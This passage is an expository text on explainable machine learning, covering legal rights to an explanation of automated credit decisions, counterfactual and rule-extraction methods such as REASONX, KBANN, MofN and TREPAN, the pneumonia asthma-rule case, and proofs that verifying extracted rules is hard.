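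It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amended article on dates, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so it appears to have applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify stand-alone systems as high-risk have been postponed until December 2027. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until then, and a rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim like CK's.

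### A refusal explained by a decision tree

Suppose that a phone company screens customers with a neural network. By querying the network, it has grown a decision tree with four branches:

- two or more unpaid bills in the past two years: refuse
- fewer than two unpaid bills, at least two years at the current address: accept
- fewer than two unpaid bills, less than two years at the address, income of at least €1,500 a month: accept
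- fewer than two unpaid bills, less than two years at the address, income below €1,500: refuse

Eva has one unpaid bill, moved to her address a year ago and earns €1,400 a month. The network rejects her application. The tree also rejects it, at its last branch, because she has not lived at her address long enough for an applicant on her income. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and a lender would look for those reasons in that branch. The second and third branches provide counterfactuals. The tree would accept Eva if she had lived at her address for two years, or if she earned €1,500.

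*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that derives such counterfactuals, which the paper calls contrastive rules, from a decision tree. The tool converts each branch into a set of linear inequalities, such as "income ≥ 1,500". The user can add similar constraints, such as that an applicant's age may only increase and her place of birth must stay the same. The tool then combines these constraints with the inequalities of each branch that leads to the other outcome, and discards any combination that has no solution. The remaining combinations describe all the changed applications that the tree would accept. The user can also ask for the one closest to the original.

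The idea of looking for the closest change goes back to Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations to explainable AI in 2017. They searched for a changed input x′ by solving

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, y′ is the desired output and d(x, x′) is the distance from the original input x. The first term penalises inputs that do not produce the desired output, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The second term favours small changes. REASONX can drop the first term because the branch it is working on already guarantees the desired output, at least from the tree.

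To measure distance, REASONX can rescale every numerical feature to a range of 1 and then add up the changes. If incomes in the data run from zero to €10,000 and time at an address from zero to 50 years, an extra €100 is a change of 0.01 and an extra year is a change of 0.02, so the raise is Eva's closest counterfactual. State and colleagues acknowledge that the closest change is not always the easiest, and Eva might well find it easier to stay at her address for another year.

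### When the tree and the network disagree

The tree and the network both refuse Eva, so her application counts as a match when the company measures fidelity. Their answers to slightly different applications can still differ:

| Application | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Eva's own | refuse | refuse |
| Eva's, with an income of €1,500 | accept | refuse |
| Eva's, with two years at her address | accept | accept |
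| Eva's, but from a man | refuse | accept |

If the company trusts the tree, it will write to tell Eva that €100 more a month would have been enough. She might take on extra shifts, apply again and get a second refusal.

The company could have caught this by running the changed application through the network before it sent the letter. REASONX includes such a check. It runs a single changed application through the original model. For a rule that covers a range of applications, it draws 10,000 points from the range by default and reports the share for which the model gives the predicted outcome. It draws the points uniformly and ignores correlations between features, so the sample may contain many combinations that rarely occur in real applicants. It reports no fidelity for the rule unless the numerical features have upper and lower limits and the categories have fixed values.

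The other counterfactual, two years at the address, passes the check. It is true of the network however inaccurate the tree is, and anyone with access to the network can confirm it with one query. Wachter and colleagues' method can find such a statement without a tree. If national courts accept counterfactuals in the way the CJEU suggested, companies may be able to comply without extracting any rules.

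A true counterfactual can still omit the most important fact. This network would have accepted a man with Eva's record, but she could not tell that from a letter about her address. The letter would not meet the CJEU's standard, which requires that she be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Austrian expert's list included sex as an example of personal data. The tree's explanation is even more misleading because it looks complete but does not mention her sex.

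Some surrogate models could not reveal this even in principle. State and colleagues also tested local trees, which imitate the model only for people similar to one individual. They trained each tree on artificial neighbours who differed from that individual in numerical features such as income but had the same value for every categorical feature. If the individual is a woman, all her neighbours are women too, so the tree cannot show how the network treats men.

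The tree can also give a different result from the network for Eva's application. Suppose the company had queried the network with a different sample of applicants and grown a tree with the income limit at €1,350. That tree would accept Eva, so the branch that covers her couldn't explain why the network refused her. CK was in much the same position, having been refused a phone contract although the score showed very good credit standing.

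State and colleagues designed REASONX to give no factual rule (their term for the reason behind the actual outcome) if the tree and the model disagree, unless the user asks for an explanation of the tree's answer. Giving no reason is better than giving a false one, but the company still owes Eva an explanation and would have to find it elsewhere.

### How often the tree has an answer

State and colleagues tested REASONX on five datasets, including Adult Income, which records whether each of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. A tree with at most three questions per person agreed with the original model on 92.1% of the test cases, so it would get the model's decision wrong for 79 of every 1,000 people. The model was an XGBoost ensemble, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, so the result is not evidence that a short tree can imitate a neural network.

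Fidelity varied considerably between datasets. On South German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, it was only 76.7%, which would leave almost a quarter of applicants without a usable reason. It reached 98.3% on the larger Give Me Some Credit dataset, but about 93% of the people in that dataset belong to the same class, so a tree that always predicted this class would probably have agreed with the model most of the time. The extracted tree's disagreements with the model could be concentrated among the few people the model classes as bad risks, just as all of Rule B's disagreements fell on applicants from District 7.

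Allowing up to five questions raised fidelity on Adult Income somewhat, to 94.8%, but made the rules longer. Users can also set REASONX to return a rule only if the tree's confidence that the model would agree reaches a chosen level. With three questions and a required confidence of 95%, it produced a rule for 70 of 100 test cases, and its rules matched the model on 97.9% of the cases they covered. ANCHORS, an older tool that builds a separate rule for each decision by querying the model repeatedly, produced a rule for all 100 at the same setting, but its rules matched on only 93.0%. A lender using REASONX would therefore leave more applicants without a reason but give fewer of them a wrong one.

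A correct counterfactual can also go out of date. State and colleagues split the Adult Income data in half and trained a separate tree on each half, to imitate retraining a model on new data. For one person, the first tree would have changed its prediction if his capital gains had exceeded 5,095.5, but the second required more than 5,119. If he had raised them to 5,100 to meet the first threshold, the second tree's prediction would not have changed. The explanation of the original prediction would still be correct, and the right of access concerns decisions already made, but most people who read "you would have been accepted if" will expect to be accepted once they make the change.

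All these examples use data in labelled columns. Eva already understands what income and time at an address mean, and she can produce a payslip or a lease if the company has them wrong. State and colleagues limit REASONX to such data and consider extending it to text and images "non-trivial". If the phone company had screened Eva by video, the same method would produce a rule about the brightness of particular pixels, and she could not contest anything in it.

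## A hospital risk model and the rule that stopped its use

Readable rules can be useful before a system makes any decisions about people. In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh wanted a model to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. Their best predictor was a neural network, but they decided not to try it on patients after a separate program, trained on the same data, produced a plainly dangerous rule.

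### Two groups of patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 findings from the start of the stay, such as age, blood pressure, history of asthma and chest X-ray results. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients to predict who would die in hospital and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died.

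Because the aim was to send people home, the test concentrated on the patients each model rated safest. Among roughly the safest 30% by each model's rating, fewer than 1.5% had died. The neural network and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each finding a weight and adds up the results, both did well. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues estimated that reliably showing a difference between logistic regression and one of the other models would take about 450,000 patients, on average.

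The second study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), had fewer patients but more information about them. It used data from 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. The models had to predict a "dire outcome", which meant death, a severe complication or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had a dire outcome than to a random patient who did not. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

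A network that had also learned to predict related outcomes, such as the length of the hospital stay, scored highest, at 0.863. A set of 35 learned rules scored 0.851, which was not a statistically significant difference. Logistic regression scored only 0.774, but it had scored 0.829 when trained on half as many patients, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that their method of choosing its variables was at fault. The network's large lead over logistic regression was therefore partly due to a poorly fitted regression model.

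### The asthma rule

Neither of these papers mentions the rule that made the study famous. It comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, published about two decades after the events. Caruana was a co-author of both earlier studies. The rule was:

IF the patient has asthma THEN the risk of dying from pneumonia is lower

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a model that followed this rule might send home patients who urgently needed a hospital bed. The rule did match the records, however. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The rule did not include intensive care, so people who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to supply this explanation. The 2015 paper gives no admission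 figures to support it.

A separate rule learner, not the neural network, produced the asthma rule. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how that program worked on the 14,199 inpatients. It generated a large pool of candidate rules, then chose a subset by adding up penalties for its mistakes. Classing a patient who died as low-risk carried a larger penalty than the opposite error. With a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, the chosen rules classed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of those had died. The asthma rule probably came from these inpatients, since none of the 35 rules that the program later learned from the second group uses asthma.

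Nobody reported extracting anything from the network. Caruana and colleagues reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". Their guess is sensible, because the network had asthma among its inputs and trained on the same patients. The case is good evidence of what a readable rule can reveal, but it doesn't show that extracting rules from the network would have revealed the pattern.

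The rule learner's models in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules each, and the team that read them missed two other problems. Caruana and colleagues later found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk in the same data, perhaps because these patients too got earlier or more aggressive care.

### Why fixing asthma was not enough

The team knew several ways to repair the network, such as removing asthma from its inputs or retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried about the patterns they had not found. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If doctors treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk without anyone noticing. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the team could find that weight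 and change it. They went forward only with models they could read. The 2015 paper does not name whoever made that decision.

Cooper and colleagues nonetheless presented the network as their best model in 2005, and estimated that following its advice could save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year. The network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and five of those 394 had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital. The estimate assumes that those 132 would have done just as well at home, and asthma shows how that assumption can fail.

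The researchers had always been open about this weakness. Ambrosino and colleagues warned in 1995 that a model trained only on inpatients learns to predict "low risk for inpatient mortality", which is different from predicting who would be safe at home. The asthma rule identified a specific group of patients to whom this general warning applied, and that seems to have changed people's minds.

Readable models from this research did reach doctors. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) uses data from 14,199 inpatients to derive a rule that sorts patients into five risk classes.

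### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people should build models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes, at least for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation cannot match a black box completely. If it did, people could use the explanation to make the decisions and would not need the black box. If it matches only most of the time, it is wrong about some cases, and people have no good way to know whether theirs is one of them. Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, labelled findings.

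Rudin's argument directly challenges rule extraction, because anyone who has a complete and perfectly faithful list of rules can use the list instead of the network. A defender of extraction could accept this, since the network would still have been useful for finding the rules. The argument has less force against counterfactual explanations, which can be true of a network without being able to replace it. For example, any doctor would be alarmed to read that the network would have admitted a patient if she did not have asthma.

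The pneumonia data support Rudin on accuracy. Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 inpatients with a generalised additive model, which is the kind of alternative she has in mind. It adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving. The model had 46 f terms, each a curve that a doctor can look at on a graph, and ten g terms, each a heat map showing how two findings act together. A patient at the baseline has a risk of about 10%, and contributions that together add one to the log-odds raise that risk to about 23%.

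| Model | AUC for predicting death |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

The comparison includes no neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say the old networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put them at roughly 0.86. A hospital would have lost very little predictive performance by choosing the additive model.

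The asthma pattern appears in this model as a graph that drops below zero for patients with asthma. A doctor can delete the graph or redraw it, but deciding where to redraw it is harder. Deleting it treats an asthma patient like anyone else with the same other findings, although her risk at home is much higher. The records cannot show how much higher, because so few asthma patients went without intensive care. Other findings that tend to occur with asthma, such as wheezing, may also carry some of the same effect. Because the model is readable, a doctor can find the fault and edit it, but would need a source other than these records for the correct number.

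### Readable models for images and text

The main reply to Rudin is that this approach is much harder to apply to raw images and text. Seven of the 46 pneumonia findings came from chest X-rays, but a person had already read each X-ray and recorded, for example, whether there was fluid around the lungs. In an additive model of the raw image, each graph would describe a single pixel, which can show a rib in one patient and lung in another. This problem also affects the medical image classifiers from which researchers have extracted rules.

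Rudin's answer for images is a network that she and her colleagues built in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019). It identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, and a person can see which parts it matched. However, a deep network still calculates how similar the parts are, so it may not be clear whether it matched the colour of a wing, its shape or the lighting.

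For language, the most interesting recent attempt may be *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained small language models with most weights forced to zero, so each unit had only a few connections. For some simple tasks, they could isolate the units responsible and follow what those units did. Making the weights sparser made the models less capable, though larger models improved this trade-off. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number by current standards.

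Rudin's position is therefore strong for the pneumonia model and for a phone company that screens customers with labelled data. It is less helpful for systems that drive cars or write code, because her objection to black boxes is strongest when a readable model performs as well, and nobody has such a model for those tasks.

### London's case for testing

The philosopher Alex John London takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium is still uncertain. They have also adopted treatments based on convincing theories, then found that the treatments did not work. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful evidence that something works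 can matter more than an explanation of how.

The asthma rule looks like a counterexample, but that depends on what counts as careful evidence. The usual test in machine learning uses held-out records, which the researchers set aside during training. In this case it would not have exposed the problem. The researchers had split the patients at random, so asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. Suppose that 5% of them died with that care and 20% would have died at home. A network that predicted 5% would do well on the test, and one that predicted 20% would lose marks for giving the safer answer. The test measures the first of these quantities, while the decision depends on the second:

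- P(death | findings, usual care)
- P(death | findings, treatment at home)

Adding records of patients treated at home helps only a little. Doctors choose who goes home, and if they admit nearly everyone with asthma, the records will contain few asthma patients who stayed at home. Assigning patients to home or hospital at random would solve this, but Cooper and colleagues rejected the idea in 1997 as unethical. They suggested randomising the clinicians instead, so that some would have the model's advice and others would not. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources "without causing adverse effects on the well-being of patients".

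A trial like that tests the right thing, but it could still have missed the asthma pattern. Doctors might have ignored the bad advice, or good average results might have hidden the harm to a small group. To be confident of catching the pattern, the researchers would have had to count asthma patients separately, which they would probably have done only if they already suspected the problem. Even then, they would have discovered it by letting patients come to harm.

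The researchers could have checked for this with much less effort. Of the 46 findings, 28 have only two possible values, and asthma is one of them. They could have taken each test patient without asthma, changed that entry to "yes" and run the record through the network again. If the predicted risk usually fell, a doctor would have wanted to know why. Repeating the test for the other 27 findings would have been easy, and it requires no access to the weights. The test is arguably a small piece of pedagogical extraction, though it would miss patterns that depend on several findings at once. It also needs inputs that mean something on their own, and an X-ray image has no single entry that can be changed from "no asthma" to "asthma".

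Caruana (2017) drew a stricter lesson in a talk on transparent machine learning. He said that even with a million patients and an AUC of 0.95, a model is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. London's argument does not require that, but by London's standard the 1990s network was not ready for routine use either, because it was a candidate for a clinical trial and had not yet been through one. Reading a model's rules before a trial can serve a similar purpose to the laboratory and animal tests that drug developers run before they give a new drug to people.

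*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and still look accurate after doctors start using it. Suppose a model predicts that a certain group will do badly, and doctors withhold treatment for that reason. If the patients then do badly, the prediction looks right. The asthma error would have had the opposite effect, since deaths at home would have contradicted the low predicted risk. A hospital that only monitors accuracy could miss errors of the first kind, so it needs to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model.

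The best recent evidence for London's side comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which did this with images. More than 100,000 women had breast screening either with the usual two radiologists or with a neural network that helped decide how many radiologists should read each scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the network detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. In 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported that 1.55 per 1,000 women had cancers appear between screenings with the network, compared with 1.76 without it. Such cancers are often ones that screening missed, so the reduction in readings had not led to more missed cancers.

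The trial established this without anyone extracting a rule from the network, and a readable rule could not have established it. The trial supports a decision about a screening programme, but a woman whose cancer the network helped to miss could not learn from it why hers was missed, only that such cases are no more common than before.

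## Extracting rules from small networks: the DNA promoter experiments

Experiments in molecular biology tested rule extraction directly, unlike the pneumonia case, where the asthma rule came from a separate program. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin trained small networks to recognise promoters, the places on a strand of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They then extracted rules that biologists could compare with their own. Conditions were unusually favourable, because every input had a clear meaning and the hidden units were named before training began.

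### The task and the biologists' rules

DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. Before a protein called RNA polymerase can read a gene, it must bind to a stretch of DNA called the promoter. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used 106 sequences of 57 nucleotides each, of which 53 were known promoters and 53 came from a DNA fragment to which RNA polymerase does not bind. The network had four input units for each position, one per nucleotide, or 228 in total.

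Towell and Shavlik also had 14 rules from the biological literature. The top two were:

- promoter if contact and conformation
- contact if minus35 and minus10

"Minus35" and "minus10" are two binding sites, named for their approximate distance from the point where reading begins. Four rules for each site listed the nucleotides that had to be present. Another four rules, for "conformation", were meant to capture the twist that aligns the two sites.

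On their own, the rules classified all 106 sequences as non-promoters, getting 53 wrong. They were too strict, because each required an exact match and real promoters vary. Three of the nucleotides at the minus10 site each occur in about 85% of promoters. If they vary independently, all three occur together in only about 61%. A sequence also had to satisfy the rules for the other site and for conformation.

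### Turning rules into weights

KBANN, short for Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Network, builds a network out of such rules. The three rules from the 2019 survey show how: A if B and C; B if C and E and not D; D if E. KBANN creates a unit for each letter and connects the units as the rules do. Each condition gets a large positive weight, or a large negative one if the rule negates it. Each unit has a threshold that its weighted sum must exceed before it switches on. With weights of 4, chosen here for illustration, the network looks like this:

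| Unit | Incoming weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| D | E: +4 | 2 |
| B | C: +4, E: +4, D: −4 | 6 |
| A | B: +4, C: +4 | 6 |

If C and E are both true, D switches on and B receives 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, which is too little. No other inputs can switch B on either, so the network reproduces the flaw the expert noticed in the rules.

Where several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN creates a unit for each rule and one more unit that switches on when any of those does. It also adds connections with weights near zero between units that the rules leave unconnected. Training can strengthen these connections if the rules omit something found in the examples.

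Training adjusts the weights and thresholds in small steps, which can loosen a rule in the way the promoter rules needed. For example, a rule that requires P, Q and R could start as a unit with weights of 4 and a threshold of 10, so that it activates only when all three are true. If training lowers the threshold to 6, any two are enough. A program that edits ordinary rules would have to replace that one rule with three to get the same result.

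### From weights to M-of-N rules

To turn the trained network back into rules, Towell and Shavlik assume that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off. They then only need to find the combinations of incoming weights that exceed each unit's threshold. They also assume that training has not changed what the units stand for, so the extracted rules can keep the biologists' names.

The obvious method, which they call SUBSET, searches for these combinations one by one and writes a rule for each. For a unit that needs any 10 of 20 conditions, a complete list would have 184,756 rules. Their own method, MofN, looks for conditions that are interchangeable. Take a unit with inputs P, Q, R and S, weights of 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and −0.1, and a threshold of 6. The method has six steps:

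1. Group similar weights, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. P, Q and R form one group and S is on its own.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average. P, Q and R now have 4.0 each, and S keeps −0.1.
3. Drop any group that cannot matter. Without S, the possible sums are 0, 4, 8 and 12. With S, they are −0.1, 3.9, 7.9 and 11.9. S never moves a sum across the threshold, so it goes.
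4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights fixed, in case the earlier steps have changed when the units switch on. Here they have not, and the threshold stays at 6.
5. Write the unit as a rule: on if 4.0 × (number of P, Q and R that are true) > 6.
6. Simplify. One true condition gives 4, which is too little, and two give 8, so the rule is "2 of {P, Q, R}".

This rule matches the unit on all 16 combinations of inputs. With the original weights, the sum lies between 3.8 and 4.1 when one of P, Q and R is true, and between 7.8 and 8.1 when two are.

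The steps can also introduce errors. If S were absent and the threshold were 7.95, Q and R together would fall short at 7.9, while P with either of them would be enough. After averaging, all three pairs add up to 8.0, so no threshold can separate them.

Dropping groups is also risky, because step 3 removes any group that makes no difference on the training examples. Suppose the unit had 30 connections like S. If more than 20 were active, they would pull a sum of 8 below the threshold of 6, but the method could drop all 30 if that never happened in the training data. Towell and Shavlik say that errors in extracted rules generally come from the combined effect of weak connections that the rules leave out.

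### How good the promoter rules were

Towell and Shavlik tested accuracy on sequences left out of training. The difference between the MofN rules and the networks was not statistically significant. The MofN rules were significantly more accurate than those from SUBSET and from three programs that learned or revised rules without a network.

MofN also produced far fewer rules than SUBSET, although each was slightly longer on average. When Towell and Shavlik trained a network on all 106 sequences, MofN reduced its roughly 3,000 connections to nine rules. SUBSET's rule sets for promoters averaged 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. One of the nine reads:

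minus35 if at least 3 of: C at −37, T at −35, G at −34, A at −33, C at −32

One of the original rules required these five nucleotides and a T at −36. None of the nine rules includes conformation, so the network had learned to ignore it. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that nucleotides outside the two binding sites matter less than biologists had thought.

Some other rules are harder to read. One for minus10 adds 3.8 for each match with a pattern of four nucleotides, adds 3.0 for each match with a second pattern, and subtracts 3.0 for each match with a third. The total must be above 10. Three matches with the first pattern make 11.4, which is enough unless a nucleotide in the third pattern also matches. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky", though biologists already used similar tables of weights.

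The MofN rules matched the network's answer on 99% of the promoter training examples, compared with 87% for SUBSET. Towell and Shavlik also reported that the MofN rules agreed with the network on 98% of the examples it got right but only 10% of those it got wrong. These figures are slightly inconsistent with the 99%, since an overall rate cannot be higher than both of its parts. The 10% must be based on few cases, because a trained network makes few mistakes on its training examples. On a second DNA task with many more examples, the rules agreed with the network on 95% of the examples it got right and 31% of those it got wrong.

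The promoter task has only two possible answers, so when the rules disagree with a mistaken network, the rules are right. They were therefore like Rule B in the loan example, which made better decisions than the network but did not show its errors. On the second task, the rules were even slightly more accurate than the networks. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction removes accidental patterns the network picked up from its training data. This helps if the aim is a good classifier, but it may also remove the explanation for a network's mistake.

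They also ran a test in which they knew the true rules, using 432 imaginary figures that covered every combination of six features such as head shape and jacket colour. They deliberately corrupted the true rules, built a network from the corrupted version, trained it and extracted rules from it. For an easy set of rules, MofN recovered the originals exactly in four of five versions and added some useless conditions in the fifth. For a harder set, the network failed to learn its training examples in seven of 15 versions. When extraction succeeded, the rules gave the same answer as the network for all 432 figures, so fidelity was complete for every possible input. Nobody could check the promoter rules this way, because there are about 2 × 10³⁴ possible sequences of 57 nucleotides.

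MofN depends on starting with a network built from rules. If the original rules lack a concept the task requires, training may give an existing unit a new meaning, making its old name misleading. Researchers have since looked for M-of-N rules in deep image networks, whose hidden units have no names.

### Growing a tree from queries

TREPAN, the query-based method that Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, does not need a network built out of rules. It grows its tree one question at a time, and each question can be an M-of-N condition. To choose where to add the next question, it scores each unfinished branch n:

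f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A branch that receives 40% of inputs and has a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. A branch that receives 10% of inputs and has a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second branch first.

Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data in the lower branches because each question divides the examples further. TREPAN can generate more examples by creating inputs that satisfy the conditions leading to a branch, filling in the remaining values at random according to how often they occur in the training data, and labeling each input with the network's output. It considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing a question. However, it draws each value separately, so, like the fidelity check in REASONX,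 it may test many combinations that rarely occur.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks, including a larger promoter set with 468 sequences. They limited each tree to 15 questions.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Questions in tree | Network errors repeated by tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 40% |
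| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 83% |

The last column does not appear in their paper, but it follows from the others because each task has two classes. If the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so:

errors in common = (network's error rate + tree's error rate − rate of disagreement) / 2

For promoters this gives (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2, or 3.75% of all sequences. The network was wrong about 9.4%, so the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes. On the others, the tree would explain an answer that the network did not give. On the heart disease data, the tree repeated nine out of ten of the network's errors, so it is much more useful to a patient who suspects that the network was wrong about her.

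Rudin would ask why anyone should train the network at all. C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data, scored 84.4% on promoters, and TREPAN's lead over it was not statistically significant. TREPAN's lead was significant on the other three tasks, so extracting a tree from a network worked better there than learning one directly. TREPAN's trees were also fairly compact, with 10 questions on the protein-coding task compared with 155 for C4.5.

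Researchers still benchmark new methods against TREPAN, as Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) did in *CORTEX*. Others have tested how well people understand TREPAN's trees.

### What logicians could prove

Good test results do not guarantee that a rule describes the network's behavior on untested inputs. Some researchers in neural-symbolic computing have tried to prove mathematically that rules hold for such inputs. An important early result concerns CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming), a successor to KBANN. According to d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, this result showed that neural networks can approximate the fixed-point operator of a propositional logic program with negation.

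A logic program is a set of if-then rules, and its fixed-point operator applies all of them once to a set of statements. Repeating this until nothing changes gives the program's conclusions. If C and E are given as facts, the three rules about A, B and D work out as follows:

| Round | True statements | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C, E | given |
| 1 | B, C, D, E | E gives D; B holds because D was not yet true |
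| 2 | A, C, D, E | B and C gave A; B no longer holds because D is true |
| 3 | C, D, E | A no longer holds because B is gone |
| 4 | C, D, E | nothing changes |

CILP feeds the network's outputs back into its inputs, so each pass carries out one round. This program settles down, but a program with the single rule "P if not P" never does, because P switches between true and false every round.

This result supports the compiler half of the neurosymbolic cycle, because someone who encodes a suitable set of rules in a network knows what it will compute. Explaining a network requires going in the other direction, from network to rules, and the result does not show that a network trained on data corresponds to any short program.

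d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay addressed it in 2001 with an extraction method that they proved to be sound. An extracted rule is sound if the network gives the stated output for every input that meets the rule's conditions. Rule B in the loan example is not sound, because it promises a loan to applicants from District 7 whom the network refuses. Soundness differs from fidelity in allowing no exceptions. On the other hand, a sound set of rules may be silent about many inputs, so it could leave some applicants without a reason but would never give anyone a false one.

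The method narrows its search by putting the inputs in a partial order. In the worked unit, switching on another of P, Q and R can only raise the sum. So once P and Q are known to be enough, the method need not test P, Q and R together, and once P alone has failed, it need not test the case where all three are off. But this does not save enough work in large cases. If a unit needs any 15 of 30 conditions, more than 155 million combinations are just enough to switch it on, and none of them follows from another. According to the 2019 survey, this kind of combinatorial search does not scale to current networks.

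### Why checking a rule is hard

Golea proved in 1996 that finding rules is NP-hard in many cases. That result doesn't rule out guessing a good rule quickly and then verifying it, which most practical methods would need to do. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that verification is hard as well. For networks of ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged, deciding whether a rule always holds is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but nobody knows an efficient general method for establishing that there are none.

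Wurm's proof converts a famous logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about a rule. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "P or Q or not R" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. No known method solves every such puzzle efficiently. Wurm builds a network from the puzzle in three stages:

- For each variable, one unit represents the variable and another its negation.
- For each clause, a unit outputs 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 if none is.
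- With q clauses, the last unit adds up their outputs and subtracts q − 1, with zero as the minimum.

The final output is 1 if all the clauses are true and 0 otherwise. With five clauses, for example, five true ones give 5 − 4 = 1 and four give 4 − 4 = 0. The rule "for all inputs between 0 and 1, the output is less than 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Inputs such as 0.5 cannot make the output 1 when the puzzle is unsolvable, because rounding them would leave some clause with no true part. An efficient method for checking rules would therefore also solve 3SAT efficiently.

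The same result holds for propositional rules and for M-of-N rules. Wurm also shows that checking whether a set of rules contradicts itself, or whether it determines an output for every input, is at least as hard as checking one rule. He writes that he knows of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Craven and Shavlik had already credited Thrun with a method in 1995 that could check an M-of-N rule against a network.

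These proofs concern the worst case. The unit in the worked example takes only 16 checks, and many real networks may be easier to check than the ones built from puzzles. But it matters for accountability that a rejected applicant can refute a company's rule with one case in which the network behaved differently, while the company may have no practical way to show that no such case exists.

### A current method on a smaller task

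Researchers are still extracting rules from networks' hidden layers. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) converts a trained network into an answer set program, a type of logic program that, like the rules above, can contain "not". The method requires no rules beforehand. It works backwards from the output, using a standard tree-learning program to find conditions on the last hidden layer that predict the output, then conditions on the previous layer that predict each of those conditions, and so on back to the inputs.

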